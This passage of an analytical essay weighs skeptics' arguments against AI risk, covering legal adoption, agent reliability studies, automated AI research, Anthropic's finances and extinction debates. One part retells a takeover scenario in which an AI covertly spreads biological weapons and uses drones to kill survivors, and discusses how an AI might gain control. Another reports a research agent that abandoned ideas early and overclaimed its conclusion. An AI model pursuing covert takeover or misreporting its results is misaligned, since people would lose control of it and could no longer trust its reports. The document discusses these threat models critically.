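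Regulation is one obstacle. More than 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York provides a response form with boxes to tick, but one of them is for "laches", a defense based on the other side's delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form. It won a court order protecting it from the state's rules against practicing law without a license, but a federal appeals court threw the order out. A company that offered the same help through AI would face the same legal uncertainty. But debtors can already ask ChatGPT about the form, so these rules probably restrain companies more than users.

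The adversarial system is harder to get around. If AI cuts the cost of each document to a fifth and both sides produce five times as many, the case costs the same. Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents went digital. They became easier to search, but there were far more of them, and lawyers could overwhelm their opponents with them. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in large lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too weak to show that digitization caused the increase.

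The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation to two to five times its current level. By his estimate, moving all the money for civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by 30% at most. Even if litigation only doubled, courts with 30% more capacity would have about 54% more work relative to their capacity than they do now (2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.54).

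The best evidence that institutions matter comes from Utah and Arizona, which both allowed new kinds of legal business, including firms owned by nonlawyers. Lawyers and commerce groups asked both states' supreme courts to restrict them. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorized businesses grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court tightened the requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. The same AI models were available in both states. However, these figures don't show whether clients paid less or how much AI the businesses used.

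The legal example also supports only the narrower claim that AI's benefits will be slow to arrive, not that all its effects will be. If cheap lawsuits swamped the courts within two years, that would be a large, rapid and harmful effect of AI. Institutions that delay a technology's benefits do not necessarily delay its harms. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this about attackers, who don't wait for others to adopt the technology, but it also applies to legal uses.

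### Capable but unreliable agents

A model that can do a task may still be a poor basis for a product. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably the capability–reliability gap. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure it in AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. From aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, they took four properties:

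- consistency: the agent behaves the same way each time
- robustness: it copes when conditions change
- predictability: its confidence shows when it is likely to fail
- safety: its failures do limited damage

They broke these down into twelve metrics. The one for consistent outcomes shows how their approach differs from ordinary testing. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is

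(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every task scores 0.2², or 0.04. An agent that always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. Both are 60% accurate, but a company could safely use the second by not giving it the tasks it fails.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in GAIA require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The tasks from τ-bench simulate customer service at an airline, and the team used only 26 of the 50 because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

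Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Agents usually coped with a broken tool, but many still failed when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Safety improved, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules, and the mistakes that remained were mostly about money, such as wrong refunds. The newest models' stated confidence also matched their success rates better, although on GAIA it was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones.

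The overall score is a poor measure of how useful agents have become. The team deliberately made its metrics independent of accuracy, so an agent that goes from always succeeding at half its tasks to always succeeding at 90% of them becomes far more useful while its outcome consistency stays at 1. Getting the same result each time makes up only a ninth of the overall score, while using the same steps and the same resources makes up two-ninths, and many customers would not care about those. The team grants that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but replies that current models are far from perfect. The individual results, such as the failures after rewording, are more convincing than the overall score.

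Unreliability also slows adoption less when somebody checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues say that coding assistants spread despite their faults because programmers review the code. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant even if it shouldn't manage a database unsupervised.

People have taken up AI quickly. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor played down a famous chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They attributed the growth to curious early adopters and said the number had apparently only doubled a year later. By late 2026, more than a billion people used AI. They had warned that "deployment is not diffusion", since what matters is how much people use a tool and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Their point about depth of use is fair,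 but a billion users within four years is hard to reconcile with a long delay in early adoption. The user count is much weaker evidence about adaptation, where they expect the hardest obstacles.

### Whether AI research escapes the limits

AI companies avoid many of these obstacles when they use AI for their own research. The same organization invents the method, builds the tool and employs the people who use it. The work requires no professional license, and a computer can score many of the results. The speed limits are therefore most likely to fail in AI research, which is also where recursive self-improvement would begin.

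Narayanan and Kapoor told the authors of the scenario AI 2027, with whom they have often debated, that self-improvement was not a crux for them. Even if methods improved at any speed you like, they argued, products and diffusion would still move at human speed. They also expect research to have bottlenecks of its own. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explained this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

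1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

They wrote that a hundredfold speedup of the parts AI can do would make only a small difference overall if hard bottlenecks remained. The formula is very sensitive to how much work remains:

| Share of research that AI makes 100 times faster | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, economists have similarly argued that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them. Amdahl's law is therefore not reassuring by itself; someone also has to find out which parts of research AI cannot do.

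Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made a start in July with *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a budget for experiments. It could search the web, but the original papers were not online. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

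The agents did the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the team had to patch. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers thought the agents' opening ideas resembled their own early ones, but they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

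The agents gave up on good ideas too fast. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the detection problem and discarded all of them within 14 hours, based on small experiments. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap". Both agents received plenty of criticism from AI reviewers and mostly responded by adding caveats. Each finished with over half its model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the team gave it the detection question in a different setup, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

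Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and each already had a preferred answer to the question. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the scores were so low that bias probably didn't decide the outcome. Agents can complete some long tasks. In an earlier test for the same project, described in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store.

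The study's AI reviewers, however, spotted many of the faults that the human experts later complained about. If AI can reliably recognize bad research, companies can use its judgments to train agents to do better research, and the bottleneck might not last. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but they cannot test it with two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

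Companies may not need such open-ended research if they can make enough progress by improving what they can measure. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed, however, that OpenAI's 81-page technical document did not mention this.

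Automating coding speeds up only part of research. If coding takes up half of researchers' time, for example, even instant coding would only double their pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick progress on things companies can measure, such as the efficiency of existing systems, but they don't think it will lead to explosive progress overall. That view would be hard to maintain if models began to improve much faster across the board than past trends predict, because this would suggest that research has no firm speed limit of its own.

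Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument would hold even if AI research accelerated greatly, since improving models ten times faster would not make judges read any faster. Acceleration is a bigger problem for their safety argument. A company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one has already deployed it, before any customer, court or licensing board has had a chance to object. Control then depends almost entirely on what the company does internally.

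### The position in November 2026

On November 10, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and set out four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. The third is that institutions provide stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defenses against AI's risks, and that alignment is only one of them and resilience is the most neglected.

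The theses are consistent with the 2025 essay but differ in emphasis. They don't include the word "normal", which Watters (2026) was still objecting to two weeks later in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. The essay had said decades, but the theses give no timescale, which makes the view easier to defend and harder to test.

The "missing quadrant" is part of a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives in the same quadrant as some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups expect sufficiently capable AI to overcome the obstacles. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them are in the opposite quadrant. STABL aims to take both AI and the obstacles seriously.

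Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A skeptic might reply that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than finding drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree but ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make trials faster. This project is in some tension with the older argument from 2025, in which slow institutions were a large part of the reason to stay calm. If STABL helps to speed institutions up, the benefits of AI will come sooner, but society will have less time to notice what is going wrong.

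Self-improvement, which had been "barely worth a mention" in the original essay, is now the first item on the research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most self-improvement forecasts, and they want early warning if they are wrong. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do when success is hard to check. They plan to repeat the research test regularly with newer models. An agent that reaches a dead end on the first day and starts again would be a good sign that the chasm is closing.

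## The argument that the AI business will collapse

If organizations take decades to adapt to AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, companies that have staked their finances on rapid growth could be in serious trouble. Zitron thinks they will run out of money. In his July 2025 guide to the AI bubble, Zitron called it "deeply unstable, built on vibes and blind faith". Taken together, his posts make an argument with four steps:

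1. AI companies spend more on running their models than customers pay to use them.
2. They therefore depend on investors, lenders and deals among the same few firms.
3. The models have stopped improving much, so customers won't start paying enough.
4. The money will run out and the industry will shrink.

Most software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, so growth eventually makes up for early losses. But if each new customer costs more to serve than they pay, growth increases the losses.

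### Subscriptions and tokens

Anthropic charges some customers a flat monthly fee and others by the token. In a March 2026 post, *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, Zitron argued that the flat fee was a trap. By his figures, someone on the $20 plan can use up to $163 worth of tokens a month. He assumed the 38% gross margin that The Information had reported, so those tokens would cost Anthropic $101 (163 × 0.62). The company would lose $81 a month on a customer who used the full amount.

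Zitron doubted that Anthropic could fix this by charging everyone per token, because people on a flat fee never learn what a request costs, and nobody can tell in advance how many tokens a task will take. In his example, a company pays $240,000 a year for 100 engineers' subscriptions. If each engineer used $25 of tokens a day, the annual bill would rise to $912,500. At Anthropic's published average of $6 a day, it would be only $219,000. He dismissed that average as "a silly number for anybody coding", but his evidence was a handful of heavy users describing their own bills.

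Zitron also rejected the popular comparison with Uber, which lost about $30 billion before it made a profit. Uber charged by the ride from early on, so its customers didn't have to change their habits when prices rose. He is right that AI companies also have to keep training new models, and a fair test of his argument has to include that cost, which gross margins leave out.

His view of the costs was reasonable when he formed it. He reported in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* that Anthropic had paid Amazon $1.35 billion for computing in 2024. The Information had put Anthropic's revenue that year at $400 million to $600 million, less than half of what it paid Amazon.

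### Debt and the same few firms

In March 2026, Zitron wrote in *The Beginning Of History* that AI startups get their money from venture capital funds, which get it from pension funds and insurers, while data center developers borrow heavily to buy chips. SoftBank was also trying to borrow $40 billion to pay for a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. Zitron expected the war in Iran to push up oil prices, inflation and then interest rates, which would make this borrowing more expensive.

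He also suspects that the industry is funding some of its own sales. He cited a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA put down a $150 million deposit while a data center developer was trying to sign Meta as a tenant. In *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*, he named the coding company Cursor as Anthropic's largest customer and said that, according to several sources, it spent more than its entire revenue on access to models. If so, some of Anthropic's revenue came from Cursor's investors.

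Zitron has much less evidence that the models have stopped improving. He said in January 2026 that they were "basically the same as they were a year ago", according to Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Ten months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Without this claim, the financial argument could hold only if customers refuse to pay for the improvements.

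### The dispute over 2025 revenue

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a federal court that the company had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date". Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk. The figure was puzzling because the company had just reported annualized revenue of $19 billion. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so $19 billion means roughly $1.6 billion in that month.

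Zitron converted each run rate announced since January 2025 into a month's revenue. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), a blog post that takes his side, lists ten of these monthly figures, which add up to $5.45 billion. Zitron estimated another $1.21 billion for the gaps between announcements, which brings the total to $6.66 billion. For 2025 alone, he got $3.64 billion. News outlets had reported $4.5 billion, and he wrote that there wasn't "a chance in Hell" of that being true.

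Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, checked the spreadsheet and found four mistakes, which Luu quotes. The run rates that Anthropic announced around those dates make it possible to estimate how much the mistakes matter.

| Period in 2025 | Zitron's mistake | Approximate correction |
|---|---|---|
| February 1–10 | Left out | +$30 million |
| March 1–10 | Counted twice | −$40 million |
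| August 21 to October 21 | Two months counted as one | +$420 million to $580 million |
| October 21 to November 1 | Left out | +$210 million |

The corrections add between $620 million and $780 million to Zitron's figure for 2025. The new total of $4.3 billion to $4.4 billion is close to the number he had called impossible.

The court figure also has an innocent explanation. In a forum thread that latinodev started, a commenter quoted a Reuters Breakingviews column in which a person familiar with the matter said that the $5 billion covered only 2023 to December 2025. About $3 billion of Zitron's $6.66 billion came from 2026. Rao's wording was confusing, since "to date" in a March document normally means up to March.

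Zitron does not appear to have answered Lee in public, and a forum commenter, simianwords, accused him of refusing to fix the error. That May, Zitron (2026) repeated the $6.66 billion total without correction in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. He also wrote that he couldn't wait for Anthropic and OpenAI to file their S-1s, the detailed disclosures US companies make before selling shares to the public.

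### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's S-1, filed on October 26, 2026, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debts that Anthropic can repay in shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes are worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though no cash has left the company. Without that charge, the loss was $8.3 billion, of which $693 million came from the company's operations.

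The operating figures are the relevant test of Zitron's argument because they include the cost of training. Total operating costs equal revenue plus the operating loss.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Operating costs | $3.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.75 | $1.04 |

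Revenue grew more than thirteenfold and costs about fivefold. At least for this period, Zitron was wrong to write in May that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue "and will continue to do so in perpetuity".

He was also wrong that Anthropic's customers pay less than it costs to serve them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of supplying tokens to customers at $2.4 billion, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Even if that whole $9.7 billion had been serving costs mislabeled as research, the total of $12.1 billion would still be well below revenue.

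About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and the other 20% came from subscriptions. Zitron had said in the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* that nobody had any idea of the split, because the companies did not publish it. Subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion, more than Anthropic spent on serving all its customers. Some heavy subscribers surely cost more than they pay, but subscribers as a group probably don't.

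Zitron had a better objection to the second-quarter profit. Anthropic had agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a discount in May and June, and he argued that the discount created the profit. The discount was worth at most $2.5 billion, if SpaceX charged nothing for those two months. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the quarter, which leaves out the cost of employees' pay in shares and charitable donations, was about $2.2 billion, or 19% of its $11.5 billion in revenue. The discount might account for all of that profit, but it can't account for the longer trend, because adding $2.5 billion to the half-year's costs would raise them only to $1.20 per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, after the discount had ended, the adjusted margin fell to 11% but stayed positive, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

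Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable. In the first half, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash from its operations than it spent, but it made a small operating loss under standard accounting rules. He also notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In March, Zitron had written that Anthropic "managed to turn $30 billion dollars into $5 billion", which treats the money raised as already spent.

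The accounts also settle the dispute over 2025. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) excerpts a CNBC report on an amended filing, which gives growth rates for each quarter. These rates imply that Anthropic made $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, about $1.4 billion in the third quarter and about $2.1 billion in the fourth. The total is $4.7 billion, slightly more than news outlets had reported.

These accounts cover only one company and can't show whether OpenAI loses money on its customers. Zitron has reported that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on running its models in the first nine months of 2025, on revenue of $4.3 billion. OpenAI says its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion, which is hard to reconcile with his figure. Anthropic and OpenAI are also difficult to compare because, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), they count some sales through cloud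 partners differently.

### $900 billion of promises

Two days after the filing, Zitron wrote in *Exit Liquidity* (2026) that Anthropic would never look this good again. He accused the company of misleading investors "at a scale unseen in the history of IPOs", because it had taken on more than $430 billion in obligations it couldn't cancel. The accusation is weak, since Anthropic disclosed its commitments and warned that it must grow quickly to pay for them. But the commitments are enormous. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion, and by November 10 Anthropic was reporting $900.9 billion, most for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

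The table compares the scheduled payments with what Anthropic would earn if its quarterly revenue stayed at the $17 billion it made in the third quarter of 2026.

| Period | Commitments | Revenue with no growth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $68 billion | $3 billion |
| October 2026 to December 2030 | $452 billion | $288 billion | $163 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $1,018 billion | None |

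To cover the payments due by the end of 2030, Anthropic's revenue would have to average about $26.6 billion a quarter, 57% more than in the third quarter of 2026. It grew by 47% in that quarter alone. Staff and any further computing power would cost extra, but the company could draw on its $131 billion, so it could probably survive a long period of slow growth. A large fall in revenue would be much more dangerous, because the company would have to pay for much of the computing power whether or not anyone used it.

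Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and also compete with it. Zitron is right that these companies depend on each other financially, although sales through Amazon's marketplace still come from actual customers.

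Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile of what he expects. Even if his forecasts are accurate, there is about a one in ten chance that growth will be slower than planned.

Whether customers keep paying depends on what they get. Zitron opened *Exit Liquidity* with a finding by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that there was "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Revenue per worker was rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. Zitron expected the reply that organizations hadn't fully adopted AI yet, and he called this changing the rules of the game. But Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow adaptation before these figures came out. The figures fit both a useless technology and one that organizations have barely learned to use. Zitron's reading will be much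 more plausible if customers start canceling in large numbers. Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast.

Investors are still funding AI companies. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19 was the largest ever, at $81.3 billion. SpaceX had set the previous record five months earlier. Anthropic ended the day worth $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026), less than the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that news outlets had said it wanted. Zitron had asked in May why a profitable company wouldn't go public, and Anthropic has now done so. But the sale doesn't show that the price was sensible, because people eagerly buy overpriced shares during a bubble.

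### What a crash would change

If Zitron is right about AI companies' finances, new models would probably arrive more slowly. Around 80% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on research and future models. A company short of cash would probably cut this spending first, since serving customers brings in revenue. The slowdown would weaken the first claim in the risk argument.

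A crash would probably not weaken the case for AI risk enough to dismiss it. If a crash cut the first of the three 50% chances in the earlier example to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from one in eight to one in sixteen, which most people would still find intolerable for a risk to all of humanity.

Some companies could also keep going without outside investors. By Luu's figures, Alphabet, Google's parent, made an operating profit of $80 billion in the first half of 2026, about eight times what Anthropic spent on computing for research. If Anthropic failed, somebody could buy its models and keep running them. People who misuse AI would still have the existing models.

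A shortage of money might even make companies less careful. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong reason to continue that plan even when its own researchers want to slow down.

A safety writer can therefore agree with Zitron that AI shares are overpriced. People who defend the spending often point out that the British railway boom of the 1840s ruined many investors but left a railway network behind, and that people eventually used the fiber-optic cable laid before the dot-com crash. In *The Beginning Of History*, Zitron calls this reasoning "almost childlike". He argues that no earlier boom built so much infrastructure mainly for two companies. He is right that past bubbles can't show that AI investors will get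 their money back. But the risk argument depends on what happens to the technology, and both railways and the internet kept spreading after investors lost their money.

Railway track and cable stay useful for decades, while AI chips become outdated within years, so a long slump would leave less usable equipment behind this time. But trained models and research methods do not wear out.

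## Arguments aimed directly at extinction risk

Some of the skeptics' arguments would still apply even if AI became very capable and its funding never ran out. Marcus doubts that even a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can say how likely extinction is.

### Marcus's question

In September 2026, soon after resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus replied on September 10 in "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and treated him as a credible witness to what people at AI companies believe. But he saw less reason to think those people understand how the world works outside their own field.

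Marcus grants for the sake of discussion that machines are superintelligent and want to take over, though he believes neither is true of today's systems. He also sets aside the option of unplugging them, then asks how superintelligence and a motive would together lead to the death of every human being. He complains that "Doomers" imagine a war between people and machines while knowing "not the slightest thing about how war works".

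He had made this case more fully a year earlier, when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes much of the review. Marcus attributes three premises to the book:

1. Superintelligence will inevitably come, and will be smarter than people.
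2. Any AI smarter than every human will inevitably try to eliminate all humans.
3. People can do nothing to stop this except not build it.

He mostly accepts the first premise. He objects to the second on the grounds that existing systems have shown no malice. He answers the third by arguing that a superintelligence might win a war but could also lose it, and quotes the Prussian general Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy. If the first attack failed, he argues, people would unite and fight back. He also thinks the book's story of human defeat depends on a string of unlikely events: the AI decides to build biological weapons and blackmails everyone in its way, they all give in, and the authorities notice nothing.

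Marcus was already making a simpler version of the argument in 2023. He wrote that people are resourceful and live all over the globe, and that Covid had killed only about one person in 1,000. He could imagine AI contributing to a nuclear war, for example if somebody used it to wreck financial markets and Americans wrongly blamed Russia. "Extinction? I don't know," he said, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

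His review nevertheless concedes that AI might go rogue, that nobody has solved the alignment problem, that solving it will be very hard, and that AI's short-term benefits may not be worth the long-term risks. Marcus summed up his advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

### Malice and indifference

Mowshowitz liked the review but thought Marcus had misstated the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to pursue some goal so effectively that it uses up what people need to live, much as people destroy animals' habitats to build roads. They don't expect it to hate people. On this view, the good behavior of today's models proves little, because those models are too weak to reshape the world for any purpose.

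This answers Marcus's point about malice, but the argument now has to assume that a superintelligence would pursue its goal on a scale that leaves no room for people. An AI with limited aims might be indifferent to humanity and still harmless. In her review for *The Argument*, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper accepts that a superintelligence probably could kill everyone but finds that the book leaves other premises undefended.

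### The stronger player

Safety writers usually answer the demand for a detailed path to extinction with an analogy to chess. Someone playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, can be confident of losing without knowing which move will beat them. If they could predict that move, they would play as well as Stockfish does. Transformer's *Book Review* compares people facing superintelligence to the Aztecs facing guns, a weapon they could not have foreseen.

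The reply is right that not knowing how an opponent could beat you is no reason to expect to win. Marcus therefore can't conclude that people are safe just because nobody has given him a convincing story of how AI would cause extinction.

The chess analogy doesn't show that the smarter side always wins. Both players start a chess game with the same pieces, and many thousands of past games have shown how strong Stockfish is. An ordinary player would beat Stockfish if it had only a king and a few pawns. People start with the factories, power stations and armies, while an AI starts with whatever access they give it or it can steal. Mowshowitz expects people to put AI in charge voluntarily. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about human behavior that the chess analogy doesn't support. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists whether a misaligned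 AI would win as one of the questions still open.

Another problem with the Aztec comparison is that defeat by a stronger power is very different from extinction. The Spanish destroyed the Aztec state, with a great deal of help from local allies and smallpox, but more than a million people in Mexico still speak the Aztecs' language.

Marcus's remarks about war also miss part of what his opponents have in mind. According to McLauchlan in *Book of the Day*, Yudkowsky and Soares do not foresee a war; people simply die. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg 2026) quotes a similar scenario from AI 2027. An AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Unlike Moltke's enemy, these victims would not know they were at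 war. Still, the AI would have to make the weapons, the spray and the drones without anyone noticing, and the weapons would have to work the first time on a whole population.

Mowshowitz also rejects the complaint about multiplying improbabilities, because the AI in the book tries several approaches and has backup plans. If a plan has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. But an AI with ten such plans, all independent, would have a 27% chance that at least one works. The true figure would be lower, because the plans would not be independent, since a failed attack would put people on their guard. Marcus is right that any particular story is unlikely, but that alone does not make the outcome unlikely. The four claims of the risk argument differ because all of them have to be true.

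### Extinction and loss of control

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, have attempted the analysis that Marcus wants. One of them, Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team found extinction by AI possible but extremely difficult. It considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes and pandemics a bigger threat. Even a terrible pandemic might not be enough, because a disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, far more than our species needs to recover.

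Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. An AI that had permanently taken control could kill the survivors at any later time. Historically, killing a population already under someone's control has taken little technology.

This objection succeeds if the AI has taken control, so the dispute returns to whether an AI can take control. Collier reports in *More Was Possible* that safety advocates widely agree about the danger of a takeover but disagree more about whether it would mean extinction. One of Mowshowitz's readers gave a reason to doubt that it would. The reader argued that an AI would be foolish to kill people before machines could do all the work of making chips, because its own chips wear out and replacing them takes a vast supply chain full of people. The same reader added that this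 doesn't protect humans from losing control.

Marcus therefore has a good case against confident predictions that everyone will be dead by 2030, but a much weaker one against existential risk, because people could survive and still permanently lose control. Mowshowitz points out that the practical conclusion hardly depends on the difference. If a superintelligence has a large chance of winning, as Marcus accepts, that is reason enough not to build one.

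### Where the probabilities come from

People disagree about how large the risk is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20% and that Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from living normal lives, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. The show notes for *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Marcus's debate with the podcaster, gave the choice as about 50% or less than 1%. People often compare these numbers, although they describe different events over different periods.

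The journalist Josh Marshall wondered where the estimates of extinction risk came from. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he compared them to the pitches of technology startups, whose founders also attach numbers to things they cannot calculate.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction risk, but not to forecasting as research or as a guide for companies. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability alone does not provide one. They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject all three for AI extinction.

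The first way to estimate a risk is to look at how often it occurred in a set of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of comparable drivers. For AI extinction, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

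Deduction from a theory works well for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often a huge one occurs. They use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation the human brain performs and assume that AGI will need about as much, but even if they are right, their estimate can't be used to predict whether people would lose control.

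That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of Shapira's podcast, accuses the skeptics of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something and doesn't require a record of past cases. Alexander, in *Book Review*, mocks the idea that nothing can happen for the first time. Neither reply quite addresses the skeptics' argument. The skeptics accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and deny only that the estimates for this one are good enough to base policy on. Someone can coherently believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone without having evidence that would persuade anyone else.

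### The 2022 tournament

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the most telling evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, who specialize in prediction rather than in AI, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

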